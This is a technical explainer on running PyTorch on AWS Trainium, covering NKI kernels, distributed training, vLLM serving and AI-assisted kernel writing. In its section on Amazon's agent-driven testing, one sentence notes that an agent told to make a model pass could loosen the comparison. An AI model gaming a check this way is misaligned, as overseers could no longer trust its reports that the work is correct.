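tile = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=nl.float32, buffer=nl.sbuf)
nisa.dma_copy(dst=tile, src=x[0:128, 0:512])
nisa.tensor_scalar(dst=tile, data=tile, op0=nl.maximum, operand0=0.0)
nisa.dma_copy(dst=out[0:128, 0:512], src=tile)
```

The programmer reserves space on the chip, copies the data in, runs one instruction on 65,536 numbers and copies the result out. A GPU kernel for ReLU is easy to translate to Trainium, but a fast attention kernel depends on how the GPU's threads share memory, so the programmer has to redesign it.

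Triton is a more portable kernel language whose programs also work on tiles. Ringlein (2025), of IBM, presented a Triton version of vLLM's attention code that runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs.

As of mid-November 2026, Triton kernels apparently can't run on Trainium. AWS describes NKI's way of defining and registering kernels as similar to Triton's, but its TorchNeuron documentation gives no method for running Triton code. Developers who know Triton will find NKI easier to learn, but they still have to rewrite their kernels.

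Triton support alone wouldn't guarantee speed either. Huawei's Ascend chips run Triton, but *Development Differences Between Ascend and GPUs* explains that developers have to divide the work differently. On a GPU, a Triton program can split its work into almost any number of pieces, and the hardware distributes them. On Ascend, the number of pieces can't exceed the number of physical cores.

### Inside a NeuronCore

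Kernel authors have to plan for separate engines and separate memories. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* gives these figures for one core:

| Part | Size or speed | Job in an attention kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor engine | 79 teraflops in 16-bit, 315 in MXFP8 | Both matrix multiplications |
| Vector engine | 1.2 teraflops in 32-bit | Row maximums and sums |
| Scalar engine | 1.2 teraflops in 32-bit | Exponentials |
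| GPSIMD engine | 128 numbers per cycle | Irregular work, such as masks |
| SBUF | 32 MiB | Holds the tiles in use |
| PSUM | 2 MiB | Collects the results of matrix multiplications |

The cores also share the chip's device memory. SBUF (state buffer) has 128 partitions, which the engines process in parallel. A tile's first dimension runs across the partitions, so it can't exceed 128.

On a GPU, caches automatically keep recently used data close to the processors. On Trainium, software has to do this. According to AWS's *About Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI)*, the kernel or the compiler controls every transfer between the memories, which makes performance more predictable. But a poorly planned kernel will be slow, because no cache automatically retains data that the kernel's author forgot to keep nearby.

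Each engine has its own list of instructions and runs independently. *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (He and Cong, 2026) explains that the program keeps the engines in order with semaphores, which are counters that one engine raises and another waits for. NKI programmers don't usually manage semaphores. They write the operations in sequence, and the compiler lets independent ones overlap.

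In the attention example, the Scalar engine takes about 0.44 milliseconds to compute 67 million exponentials, because it handles 128 32-bit numbers per cycle, or 154 billion a second. The Tensor engine needs just as long for the matrix multiplications. The two jobs take 0.87 milliseconds if they run one after the other, and half as long if the kernel overlaps them perfectly. Trainium3 also has a new instruction that computes exponentials on the Vector engine four times as fast.

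The GPSIMD engine has eight small general-purpose cores, but on Trainium2 and Trainium3 NKI offers only a fixed set of instructions for them. Amazon's tool for writing C++ programs for this engine supports only older chips, and AWS put the tool into maintenance mode in October 2026.

He and Cong worked around this by studying how the Neuron Runtime loads GPSIMD code, then inserting their own C++ programs into finished NEFFs. They tested the method on Trainium3 with Engram, a part of the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model that looks up short word sequences in a large table. Their method made the lookups up to 4.95 times as fast and Engram as a whole up to 1.14 times as fast. AWS doesn't support this method, and an SDK update could break it.

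### A tiled matrix multiplication

The Tensor engine's basic instruction, `nc_matmul`, multiplies small tiles. As AWS's *nki.isa.nc_matmul* describes, the engine first loads one tile, which stays in place, and then streams the other through it. The first can be up to 128 by 128 and the second up to 128 by 512. A kernel for larger matrices has to cut them up, as in this version, adapted from the tutorial AWS's *Matrix multiplication*:

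```python
@nki.jit
def matmul_kernel(xT, w):              # xT is K by M, w is K by N
    K, M = xT.shape
    N = w.shape[1]
    out = nl.ndarray((M, N), dtype=xT.dtype, buffer=nl.shared_hbm)

    for m in range(0, M, 128):
        for n in range(0, N, 512):
            acc = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=nl.float32, buffer=nl.psum)
            for k in range(0, K, 128):
                a = nl.ndarray((128, 128), dtype=xT.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
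                b = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=w.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
                nisa.dma_copy(dst=a, src=xT[k:k+128, m:m+128])
                nisa.dma_copy(dst=b, src=w[k:k+128, n:n+512])
                nisa.nc_matmul(dst=acc, stationary=a, moving=b)
            tile = nl.ndarray((128, 512), dtype=xT.dtype, buffer=nl.sbuf)
            nisa.tensor_copy(dst=tile, src=acc)
            nisa.dma_copy(dst=out[m:m+128, n:n+512], src=tile)
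    return out
```

The kernel expects `x` with its rows and columns swapped, because the dimension that the multiplication sums over has to run across the partitions. It also assumes that M and K are multiples of 128 and N is a multiple of 512. For each tile of the output, it does the following:

1. It reserves `acc` in PSUM, in float32.
2. It copies one tile of each input from device memory to SBUF.
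3. `nc_matmul` multiplies them. The first call writes to `acc`, and later calls add to it.
4. After the last `k`, the kernel converts the result to the output's number type, copies it to SBUF and then to device memory.

This gives correct results but loads too much data. For two 4,096 by 4,096 bfloat16 matrices, it loads every tile of `x` eight times and every tile of `w` 32 times. The loads total 1,280 MiB, while the inputs take up only 64 MiB.

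AWS measures the problem by counting arithmetic operations per byte loaded, which comes to 102 for this kernel. A first-generation Trainium core needs 222 to keep its Tensor engine busy, so memory limits this kernel to less than half of the engine's peak speed. Trainium2 has about the same limit. Trainium3 has faster memory and needs only about 130, so the same kernel could reach roughly three-quarters of that chip's peak.

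The tutorial's final version loads much larger blocks into SBUF, 4 MiB of `x` and 2 MiB of `w`, and uses each many times before replacing it. AWS calculates that this version performs 683 operations per byte. In the 4,096 by 4,096 example, it would load 160 MiB instead of 1,280 MiB. Larger blocks would reduce this further, as long as they fit in SBUF. The best block size therefore depends on the chip, and a kernel tuned for Trainium2, which has 28 MiB of SBUF per core, may need retuning for Trainium3.

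### Adding a kernel to a PyTorch model

The `@nki.jit` line above the function marks it as a kernel. According to AWS's *NKI Language Guide*, when the kernel is called, NKI runs the Python code once to produce a plain list of chip instructions, compiles the list, and links the result into the rest of the model's graph.

The first stage unrolls all Python loops. For the 4,096 by 4,096 grids, the short kernel above becomes 8,192 `nc_matmul` instructions and twice as many loads. Programmers can avoid such long programs by using `nl.fori_loop`, which repeats on the chip. An ordinary `print` also runs only during the first stage, so it shows a tensor's shape and type but not its values. NKI's `device_print` shows the values. According to AWS (2026), NKI 0.3.0 added a CPU simulator in April that lets programmers test kernels on an ordinary computer.

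To use the kernel like any other PyTorch operator, the developer registers it under a name with `@nki_op`:

```python
from torch_neuronx import nki_op

@nki_op("mylib::matmul", mutates_args={})
def fast_matmul(x: torch.Tensor, w: torch.Tensor) -> torch.Tensor:
    return matmul_kernel(x.T.contiguous(), w)
```

The layer from earlier becomes `h = torch.relu(fast_matmul(x, W) + b)`. It works in eager mode and with `torch.compile`, where registering the kernel prevents a graph break.

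This is enough for inference. In training, PyTorch also needs the gradients, and it can't derive them from a list of chip instructions. The developer has to provide a backward version:

```python
def save_inputs(ctx, inputs, output):
    ctx.save_for_backward(*inputs)

def backward(ctx, grad):
    x, w = ctx.saved_tensors
    return grad @ w.T, x.T @ grad

torch.library.register_autograd(
    "mylib::matmul", backward, setup_context=save_inputs)
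```

`backward` uses the same two gradient formulas that PyTorch applies automatically for `@`, and ordinary operators are good enough here. For FlashAttention, the backward version should also be a fused kernel, because ordinary operators would create the large grid of scores that the forward kernel avoids. Writing this second kernel roughly doubles the work of porting an attention kernel for training.

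A custom kernel also makes the model less portable. The `fast_matmul` operator needs another version to run on an Nvidia GPU, so changing the device name is no longer enough to move the model there from Trainium.

NKI caches compiled kernels and reuses them when the inputs have the same shapes and types, even if global variables have changed. If a kernel reads a setting from a global variable, the program may keep running the version compiled with the old value. AWS advises passing every such setting as an argument.

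### Ready-made kernels

Most developers won't need to write kernels. The Neuron Compiler automatically inserts NKI kernels for common operations, and Amazon's vLLM plug-in includes them for popular models. Developers can also call kernels from the NKI Library, Amazon's open-source collection, with a few lines of code. AWS says the library's kernels for attention and several other operations are faster than compiler-generated code.

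AWS added 14 kernels to the library in July 2026, 13 in August and 25 in October. The October group includes kernels for DeepSeek-V3.2 and for newer forms of attention in Qwen3.5 and Kimi models, as well as a FlashAttention-2 kernel for Trainium3. Each comes with a PyTorch version that gives the expected results for testing.

AWS calls the library "production-ready" but labels 51 of these 52 kernels experimental. The FlashAttention-2 kernel covers only the forward pass, so training with it requires a separate backward kernel. The choice of models also favours well-known ones, so a team with an unusual architecture is less likely to find the kernels it needs.

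### How often NKI updates break existing code

AWS released NKI as a beta in September 2024 (AWS, 2024). It declared the language stable in April 2026 with version 0.3.0, but that version required developers to update all their kernels. AWS has published migration instructions for all six versions from 0.2.0, in December 2025, to 0.7.0, in October 2026.

Some of the recent changes stop old code from working, and others silently change its results:

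| Change | Effect on existing code |
|---|---|
| 0.6.0 deprecates `nl.dynamic_range` and `while` loops that run on the chip | Still works for now; authors should switch to `fori_loop` and `while_loop` |
| 0.7.0 runs kernel code as standard Python | `==` may give a different answer for a developer's own classes |
| The release after 0.7.0 removes the setting that restores the old behaviour | Authors have one release in which to adapt |
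| October's NKI Library removes `TensorView` | Kernels that use it fail |
| October's NKI Library changes the default 8-bit format in `matmul_mxfp8` | Results change without an error |
| October's compiler changes how it shortens integers | 300 stored in 8 bits becomes 44 instead of 127 |

The most dangerous changes are those that don't raise an error. The new default in `matmul_mxfp8` has one more bit of precision and a smaller range, which suits many models. But a team comparing training runs from before and after the update could mistake the effect of the new default for that of their own changes. Tests that compare each kernel's output with that of a PyTorch version would catch most such problems.

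Trainium2 and Trainium3 normally combine two physical cores into one logical core, but a kernel uses one physical core by default. A future release will change this default to two, which may affect many kernels. Since October, compilation has failed when a kernel's setting doesn't match the compiler's.

AWS's introduction to NKI still uses the deprecated loop `nl.dynamic_range` in its examples, and its matrix multiplication tutorial uses `affine_range`, which is also deprecated. Releases come about every two months, and a company with many kernels will probably have to do some maintenance for each one, or else stay on an old SDK and miss the compiler's improvements.

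### Kernels written by AI

*Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* points out that NKI is difficult for language models because they have seen little of it in training. The language became public only in 2024, and researchers have since tested whether models can write correct NKI kernels and whether they can make existing ones faster.

In *NKI-Agent* (2026), Tang, Huan and colleagues at Amazon tested a model that writes NKI kernels for PyTorch operations. Two tools compile each kernel and compare its output with PyTorch's on a real first-generation Trainium chip, and the model gets up to ten turns to fix its mistakes. The benchmark has 250 tasks, from single operators to whole Transformer layers, and the team ran its main tests on 150 of them.

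Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6% of the tasks in one attempt without tools. With the tools, and a prompt that explained how to handle inputs with different numbers of dimensions, it solved 77.3% of all tasks and 74% of the hardest group. A much smaller model that Tang and colleagues trained on NKI examples solved 20.7% with the same tools.

The large gap suggests that Opus could write most kernels correctly with repeated attempts but had not already learned NKI's rules. In a sample run, the model first calls `nl.matmul`, and the compiler reports that no such function exists. The second attempt uses `nc_matmul` with the wrong tile shape, the third gets the sum wrong, and the fourth passes. AWS's current language guide lists an `nl.matmul`, so NKI's frequent changes probably also make the task harder for models.

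Tang and colleagues checked only whether the kernels were correct. AccelOpt, by Zhang and colleagues at Stanford, AWS and the University of Toronto, starts with correct kernels and tries to speed them up. In each of 16 rounds, one model uses measurements of six candidate kernels to propose 12 improvements to each. A second model writes two versions of every proposal, which makes 144 new kernels. The system runs them on Trainium chips, keeps six of the fastest and stores a summary of what worked for the next round.

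For the test, Zhang and colleagues built NKIBench, a set of 14 kernels from real language models. They compared each with the fastest speed the hardware could theoretically reach:

| | Trainium | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting kernels, average share of peak | 49% | 45% |
| After AccelOpt | 61% | 59% |

The Neuron Compiler generated most of the starting kernels, so these results also show how much its output could be improved in 2025. Using open models, AccelOpt matched the gains that Claude Sonnet 4 achieved through repeated attempts. On the first-generation chip, this cost about $223 instead of $5,807. Its kernel for Mamba, an alternative to attention, reached 54.6% of peak, compared with 52.7% for the best version in Amazon's tutorial. AccelOpt made little progress on a matrix multiplication too small to fill the Tensor engine.

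Neither experiment used Trainium3, and TorchNeuron doesn't support the first-generation chip that NKI-Agent ran on. The methods should still work on other chips, though the percentages may differ.

Amazon now offers similar help to customers. AWS News' *Stop hand-tuning kernels* (2026) describes Neuron Agentic Development, a set of instructions and tools that help coding agents write, debug and profile NKI kernels, analyse the results and look up documentation. In August, Amazon added a skill that moves a whole Hugging Face model to its vLLM plug-in. These tools also need updates, and AWS revised them for both NKI 0.5.0 and 0.6.0.

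Suppose a company has 40 custom CUDA kernels, and an engineer needs two weeks to rewrite each for Trainium, or 80 weeks in total. If an agent wrote correct versions of 31, about the success rate in NKI-Agent, and an engineer spent two days checking and tuning each, those would take about 12 weeks. Rewriting the other nine by hand would take 18 weeks, for a new total of about 30. These working times are assumptions, and the company would need a reliable reference implementation for every kernel, which the benchmark tasks had.

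Easier porting would help Amazon's competitors too. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's use of AMD GPUs, describes an AI workflow for tuning kernels that is expected to extend to Trainium or Google's TPUs without being rebuilt. A company with such a workflow could switch away from Trainium almost as easily as it switched to it. Automatic tuning can also speed up Nvidia's kernels. AccelOpt made 24 Triton kernels on the H100 1.27 times as fast on average. Automatic tuning could therefore make it much easier to move kernels to Trainium without making Trainium any faster relative to Nvidia's chips.

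## Training and serving across many chips

The example programs so far have used a single core. Large models need many cores, both for speed and because one core's memory can't hold everything that training stores. *TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu et al., 2025) describes training systems that have to scale across thousands of accelerators.

PyTorch divides work on Trainium among NeuronCores, not whole chips. Trainium2 and Trainium3 normally pair up their eight physical cores, so each chip appears to a program as four cores, and a full Trn2 machine as 64. "Core" here means one of these pairs. Each has 24 GiB of the chip's memory on Trainium2 and 36 GiB on Trainium3.

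### How cores combine their results

Cores exchange data through collective operations, in which every core in a group takes part. Suppose four cores train copies of a model that has only four weights. Each core has processed different examples, so each has its own gradients:

| Core | Its own gradients | After all-reduce | After reduce-scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 0, 4 | 5, 7, 3, 10 | 5 |
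| 2 | 3, 0, 1, 2 | 5, 7, 3, 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 5, 7, 3, 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 0, 3 | 5, 7, 3, 10 | 10 |

All-reduce adds the gradients for each weight and gives every core all four totals. Reduce-scatter computes the same totals but gives each core only one of them. All-gather gives every core a copy of each core's piece, without adding them. If the cores start with the single numbers in the last column, every core ends up with 5, 7, 3 and 10. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather therefore gives the same result as an all-reduce.

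PyTorch programs call these operations through the `torch.distributed` module. Nvidia's NCCL library carries them out on Nvidia GPUs, and the Neuron Runtime does so on Trainium. Many GPU scripts start with `init_process_group("nccl")`, which selects NCCL, so running them on Trainium requires changing that line as well as the device name.

### Dividing up the training

The simplest method is Distributed Data Parallel (DDP). Every core holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. An all-reduce then combines the gradients, and every copy gets the same update.

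DDP fails when one copy is too big for a core. Take a model with 8 billion weights and the common optimizer Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight. If the program stores every number in float32, at four bytes each, the memory adds up as follows:

| | Bytes per weight | Each core with DDP | Each of 32 cores with FSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 | 32 GB | 1 GB |
| Gradients | 4 | 32 GB | 1 GB |
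| Adam's two averages | 8 | 64 GB | 2 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB | 4 GB |

A core has about 26 GB of memory on Trainium2 and 39 GB on Trainium3. Adding more cores doesn't help with DDP, because each one still needs the full 128 GB. Storing everything in bfloat16 would halve the total to 64 GB, which is still more than a core on either chip has.

Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP) solves this by giving each core a different 32nd of the model. A core can't run a layer with only a fraction of its weights, so it borrows the rest for a short time:

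1. Before a layer runs, an all-gather gives every core the layer's full weights.
2. Each core runs the layer on its own part of the batch, then discards the borrowed weights.
3. In the backward pass, the cores gather the weights again and compute gradients.
4. A reduce-scatter adds up the gradients and leaves each core with the totals for its own share.
5. Each core updates only that share.

If the model has 32 equal layers, the weights each core temporarily gathers from the others take up about 0.5 GB at a time in bfloat16. FSDP requires more communication than DDP. When the cores exchange everything in bfloat16, each core receives about 15.5 GB in one all-gather or reduce-scatter of the whole model. DDP's all-reduce is equivalent to two of these operations per step, or 31 GB, while FSDP needs three, or 46.5 GB.

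The rest of the memory holds intermediate results for the backward pass. TorchNeuron supports activation checkpointing, which stores only some of these results and recomputes the others. Recomputing the whole forward pass adds roughly a third to the arithmetic, since the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward one.

In PyTorch's current version of FSDP, the developer marks the parts to divide:

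```python
from torch.distributed.fsdp import fully_shard

for layer in model.layers:
    fully_shard(layer)
fully_shard(model)
```

According to AWS, FSDP needs no configuration changes for Trainium. TorchNeuron supports both versions of FSDP and two variants, SimpleFSDP and Hybrid Sharded Data Parallel (HSDP). SimpleFSDP lets `torch.compile` capture the communication along with the arithmetic. HSDP suits larger clusters. For example, it could split 128 cores into four groups of 32, with each group holding one complete copy of the model. Each core would still store 4 GB, but it would gather weights only from its own group, and only gradients would travel between groups.

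### Splitting layers and stacking stages

Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside a layer. Suppose two cores share the example layer, `h = torch.relu(x @ W + b)`, with the inputs (1, 2, 3). The first core holds the first two rows of `W` and computes (0.5, 1). The second holds the last row and computes (3, −3). An all-reduce adds these to give (3.5, −2), the same product as before. Both cores then add the bias and apply ReLU to get (4, 0).

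PyTorch's DTensor is a tensor that records how its data is divided among a grid of devices, called a DeviceMesh. PyTorch uses that record to work out which collectives an operator needs. Developers can use one dimension of the grid for tensor parallelism and the other for data parallelism, as Ray's *Get started with 2D Parallelism* demonstrates on GPUs.

In tensor parallelism, several NeuronCores share each layer. The developer has to choose how many, and a number from a GPU script may not suit Trainium. A server with eight GPUs often uses eight-way tensor parallelism, but eight NeuronCores take up only two Trainium chips. The model's number of attention heads normally has to be divisible by the number of cores sharing each layer. Tensor parallelism works best among closely connected chips because it needs communication in every layer.

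Pipeline parallelism assigns each group of cores a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage needs the previous stage's output, so the program splits the batch into microbatches so that the stages can work on different ones at the same time. With four stages that take equally long, eight microbatches need 11 time slots, and each stage is idle for three of them, or 27%. With 32 microbatches, the idle share falls to 9%.

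TorchNeuron uses PyTorch's own module, `torch.distributed.pipelining`, for pipeline parallelism. Nvidia's NeMo AutoModel builds on the same module, according to the company's *Pipeline Parallelism*, so the method isn't tied to either company's chips. AWS names two of the module's schedules, `ScheduleGPipe` and `Schedule1F1B`. `ScheduleGPipe` runs all the forward passes first and has to keep the intermediate results of every microbatch. `Schedule1F1B` soon begins alternating forward and backward passes, so with four stages it keeps the results of at most four microbatches.

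Unlike the other methods, pipelines also require developers to configure EFA (Amazon's network adapter) and RDMA, which moves data between devices' memories without passing it through the CPUs. AWS requires this even when all the stages are on one machine, so a pipeline that worked on a single GPU server may not start on a Trn2 machine until someone sets up the network.

### Training libraries

A team that wants to train a language model from scratch can use TorchTitan, PyTorch's library for large training runs, instead of assembling these methods itself. TorchTitan is designed to combine several kinds of parallelism with minimal changes to a model's code. Amazon's version, TorchTitan Neuron, comes with AWS tutorials for basic training, for Llama and DeepSeek models with SimpleFSDP, and for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models.

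AWS directs developers to TorchTitan Neuron for mixture-of-experts models and lists DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 as supported families. These models contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token (a piece of text, often part of a word) to only a few of them. GPT-OSS-120B has 128 experts per layer and uses four for each token. If 32 cores hold four experts each, they use the all-to-all collective to send each token to the cores that hold its experts and to return the results.

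Some experts receive more tokens than others, so the number of tokens varies from core to core. In August 2026 AWS added collectives that accept a different amount of data from each core. In October it extended the all-to-all version across both racks of a Trn3 UltraServer. TorchNeuron also supports `torch._grouped_mm`, which multiplies each expert's tokens by that expert's weights. The leading underscore is a Python convention for functions that may change without notice, so developers who call it directly may have to update their code.

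For smaller jobs, many developers use Hugging Face's libraries. AWS says that Transformers, Accelerate and PEFT, like Diffusers, run on TorchNeuron without Neuron-specific code. Accelerate runs one training script on any number of devices. PEFT fine-tunes a model by training a small set of weights while the rest stay fixed. The fixed weights need no gradients or running averages, so an 8-billion-weight model in bfloat16 takes up 16 GB plus a small addition. This fits in one core's memory if the intermediate results are small enough.

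Hugging Face's earlier library for Trainium was less convenient. It needed custom versions of models to support tensor and pipeline parallelism, according to Hugging Face's *Contributing Custom Models for Training*.

### What a serving program adds

Serving a trained model requires no gradients or optimizer state, but a chatbot has to answer many people at once. `torch.compile` makes the model fast for a batch of a given shape. It doesn't group requests into batches, keep track of each conversation or accept requests over the internet.

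vLLM does these jobs, and Amazon's vLLM Neuron plug-in connects it to Trainium. As Biran (2026), in *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends*, explains, vLLM's plug-in system lets chipmakers add hardware without maintaining their own copy of the whole program. AWS's *How to use vLLM Neuron features in your deployment* gives this command to start a server:

```bash
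vllm serve meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct --tensor-parallel-size 8
```

The plug-in calls `torch.compile` when the server starts. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. Many existing applications can therefore use it by changing only the address and model name.

Batching several users' requests lets the chip reuse each weight it fetches, but in a fixed batch, short answers leave their places empty until the longest answer finishes. If a batch contains three answers of 20 tokens and one of 500, three of its four places are empty for the last 480 steps, which wastes 72% of the batch's capacity. vLLM Neuron uses continuous batching by default, which gives a free place to the next request without waiting for the others to finish.

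The server also stores attention data for every conversation. To write the next token, a model needs two sets of numbers, keys and values, from all the earlier ones, and keeping them in a KV cache avoids recomputing them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with eight key-value heads each, and each head stores 128 numbers for the key and 128 for the value:

32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 128 KiB per token

A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes up 1 GiB, so 50 of them need more than three times as much memory as the model's weights. On eight cores, each core stores one of the eight heads in every layer, which takes 16 KiB per token. Moving to 32 cores doesn't reduce the amount each core stores, because the plug-in copies each head to four cores.

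vLLM divides the cache into blocks. When requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, they can share the blocks for that text. This sharing is on by default, but AWS tells operators to set the number and size of the blocks themselves, and too few blocks leave little room to keep shared text. Storing the cache in FP8 halves its size. AWS warns that accuracy suffers if the model's files don't include suitable scaling factors.

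### Differences from vLLM on GPUs

On GPUs, vLLM can process part of a new prompt in the same batch as answers already in progress. vLLM Neuron always runs the two in separate batches, so those answers pause while the same cores process a prompt. It processes long prompts in segments. With the 8,192-token limit in AWS's example, a 32K-token prompt takes four passes.

Large services can use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers, which AWS calls disaggregated inference. The first group sends the resulting KV cache to the second over EFA. The transfer software needs `libcuda.so.1`, a library from Nvidia's driver, even on Trainium machines.

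Not all features work together. Since October 2026, the plug-in has used a new model runner by default for dense text models, meaning models that use all their weights for every token. The new runner keeps the state of each request on the chip, which avoids preparing every step on the CPU. The plug-in goes back to the older runner for mixture-of-experts and multimodal models. It also uses the older runner when a dense model uses structured outputs, which force answers into a format such as JSON, or speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. The plug-in doesn't log every switch to the older runner, so operators can check the worker log for the line confirming that the new one is in use.

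The number formats a model can use also depend on the chip. GPT-OSS can use its original 4-bit weights on Trn3 but runs in bfloat16 on Trn2, according to AWS's *GPT-OSS Model Recipe* (2026). It therefore needs over three times as much memory on Trn2. vLLM Neuron can load 8-bit weights on Trn2, although TorchNeuron's standard number types don't allow this.

### Which models each program serves

vLLM Omni Neuron, in beta since 30 September 2026, serves models that generate video. These refine a whole clip over repeated steps instead of writing one token after another. It adds a server and can divide the work on a long clip among cores.

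Amazon's SGLang-Neuron plug-in followed as a public preview on 12 November. SGLang is another open-source serving program, with its own batching, KV cache and API server. On GPUs, SGLang (2025) can also move KV cache data to CPU memory or disk. The plug-in runs language models on Trn3 and image and video models on Trn2. For language models, it can process prompts and generate answers on separate machines.

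AWS's *vLLM Neuron Plugin (Beta) Documentation* and AWS's announcements list these models:

| Program | Models | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Neuron | Llama 3 (1B, 8B, 70B), GPT-OSS (20B, 120B), Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-VL 32B (images and text), Qwen3-Embedding 8B (search) | Trn2, Trn3 |
| vLLM Neuron | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (speech recognition) | Trn2 |
| vLLM Omni Neuron | Wan 2.2 A14B (video from text or from an image) | Trn2, Trn3 |
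| SGLang-Neuron | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3 | Trn3 |
| SGLang-Neuron | FLUX.1-dev (images), Wan 2.2 A14B (video) | Trn2 |

vLLM Neuron supports a growing but still small choice of models. It started in July with only GPT-OSS and Qwen3-VL, as AWS's *Feature and model compatibility matrix* (2026) shows. TorchTitan Neuron can train DeepSeek models, but none of the serving lists includes them. Neither Kimi-K3 nor GLM-5.2 is listed for serving on Trn2 machines.

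Some customers will also lose support for their models. Amazon's older serving library, NxD Inference, works with AWS's earlier vLLM plug-in to serve Llama 4, Qwen 2.5, Qwen2-VL and Pixtral, none of which has a recipe for vLLM Neuron. In August, AWS's *AI Inference on Neuron* still directed users to NxD Inference if vLLM Neuron lacked their model. Support for NxD Inference on Trn2 and Trn3 ends with Neuron 2.34, so customers who use these models there have to port them, switch to others or stay on an old release.

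### Serving a model that isn't on the list

On Nvidia's GPUs, a missing name is rarely a problem. AWS says on its *Supported models* page for GPU containers that any model in the standard version of vLLM should work. vLLM Neuron has its own implementation of each model, so a new architecture needs a port even if the original PyTorch code already runs on TorchNeuron. (A fine-tuned Llama 3 has the same architecture as the original and shouldn't need one.) AWS's *How to onboard a model to vLLM Neuron* sets out the work:

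1. Write the model for the plug-in, including the size of its KV cache and how to divide its weights among cores.
2. Register it with vLLM.
3. Compile it and run a quick test.
4. Check its accuracy.
5. Measure its speed.

AWS suggests that developers start by copying its Llama code for dense models and its GPT-OSS code for mixture-of-experts models. According to AWS's *Canonical Model*, comments in the GPT-OSS code mark the parallelism sections to keep and the model-specific sections to change.

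Even so, AWS says a port usually takes several days, unless a coding agent does it with Amazon's porting skill. Checking accuracy is essential either way, because some mistakes produce no error message. For example, language models encode the order of words by rotating pairs of numbers, and there are two common ways to pair them. If the port uses the wrong one, the model still runs, but its output is nonsense.

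Developers can also skip the plug-ins, call `torch.compile` themselves and write their own server. This may take only a short program for an image classifier with inputs of one size, but a chatbot server would need its own continuous batching and KV cache. vLLM already provides both, so porting the model to vLLM is usually less work.

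## What the tests and measurements show

People outside Amazon have confirmed that popular models run on TorchNeuron, but the evidence that the models give correct answers comes mostly from Amazon. Nearly all the published speed figures compare Trainium with earlier results on Trainium, so they can't show whether it is faster than an Nvidia GPU.

### Which models run

AWS says "many" PyTorch architectures run on TorchNeuron, including language, vision, video and state-space models. Hugging Face's lookup page is the most useful public check on this, because anyone with a Trainium machine can repeat its tests. Corvoysier says the page first shows models that Hugging Face selected from the most downloaded and trending ones on its site. Amazon had the most reason to get these models working, so a high success rate among them would be weak evidence that a model with an unusual design would run.

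Hugging Face's engineers got a Trainium3 machine for a month through a partnership with AWS. Corvoysier (2026) recounts in *Taking Trainium3 to the Track* that they spent most of that time testing models and "getting more of them to work", so some did not work at first. According to PyTorchKR, Hugging Face was confident enough in the results to advise its Trainium users to switch from Optimum Neuron, its library for Amazon's chips, to its standard libraries.

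SemiAnalysis engineers hit a couple of bugs when they tried TorchNeuron on Trainium3, but they were impressed by how much hardware Amazon devotes to automated testing. Chen and Patel write that Amazon uses up to 80,000 physical cores, the equivalent of 10,000 Trainium3 chips, and that other chipmakers were reluctant to give their engineers even a stable set of test machines. The testing matters because TorchNeuron has a new release about every two months, and each one can break something that worked before.

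Amazon's launch post also quotes Jana van Greunen, director of PyTorch engineering at Meta, who welcomes the wider choice of hardware but gives no test results (Simpson).

AWS has already followed the beta with an update, Neuron 2.33.1. Five of the seven releases before 2.33 also had follow-up updates, so this one isn't a sign of unusual trouble.

### Amazon's checks on the answers

PyTorch comes with tests for its ATen operators. They run each operator on sample inputs of different shapes and data types, and compare the outputs with a reference. AWS runs these tests on TorchNeuron for both the forward and backward pass, and says it publishes the results with each release.

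A model can hit a faulty operator even when the overall pass rate is high. If 99% of operators gave correct results and failures were spread at random, a model that used 60 different operators would have only a 55% chance of avoiding every faulty one (0.99^60). The real odds are probably better, because failures tend to affect rarely used operators. Developers still learn more by looking up the operators in their own model than from the overall pass rate.

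Gradients are harder to test because PyTorch's usual check needs float64, which TorchNeuron runs as float32. The check changes an input by 0.000001 and measures how much the output changes. For the function x² at x = 3, where the gradient is 6, the output should rise from 9 by about 0.000006. Near 9, float32 can only represent steps of about 0.000001, so rounding can make the measured gradient wrong by several percent. Testers can instead compute the gradients on a CPU and compare them with the chip's.

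Amazon also tests with AI agents. In *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon's new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips*, Hundt (2026) credits "a thorough evaluation process driven by agentic AI" with helping to make models run reliably. Agents suit this work because each model needs its own inputs and setup, and each failure has to be traced to a cause. How much the process proves depends on how many models it covers and how strictly it compares their outputs. Fixing the pass mark beforehand also matters, because an agent told to make a model pass could do so by loosening the comparison.

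Even a perfect score on single operators wouldn't rule out mistakes in whole models, because `torch.compile` joins operators into larger programs. A user's *Bug report* on GitHub describes such a mistake in Amazon's older software. The Neuron Compiler accepted YOLO26, a model that finds objects in images, but its compiled attention function gave wrong results without any error message. The model's results matched those from a CPU 96% of the time on the first Inferentia chip, but only 44.7% of the time on Inferentia2 and the first Trainium chip.

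TorchNeuron doesn't support any of those chips, and it uses a newer compiler. But that compiler belongs to the same line, and in October AWS was still fixing bugs in it that could produce wrong results.

### Why two chips give different numbers

The match was only 96% even on the chip that the user considered correct. Two chips rarely give identical results for the same model, because computers round numbers during a calculation, and the order of the steps affects the rounding.

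Two chips could follow the rules of bfloat16 exactly and still disagree because they add numbers in different orders. For example, bfloat16 can't represent 257, so a chip that adds 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right rounds back to 256 each time. A chip that adds the two ones first gets 258.

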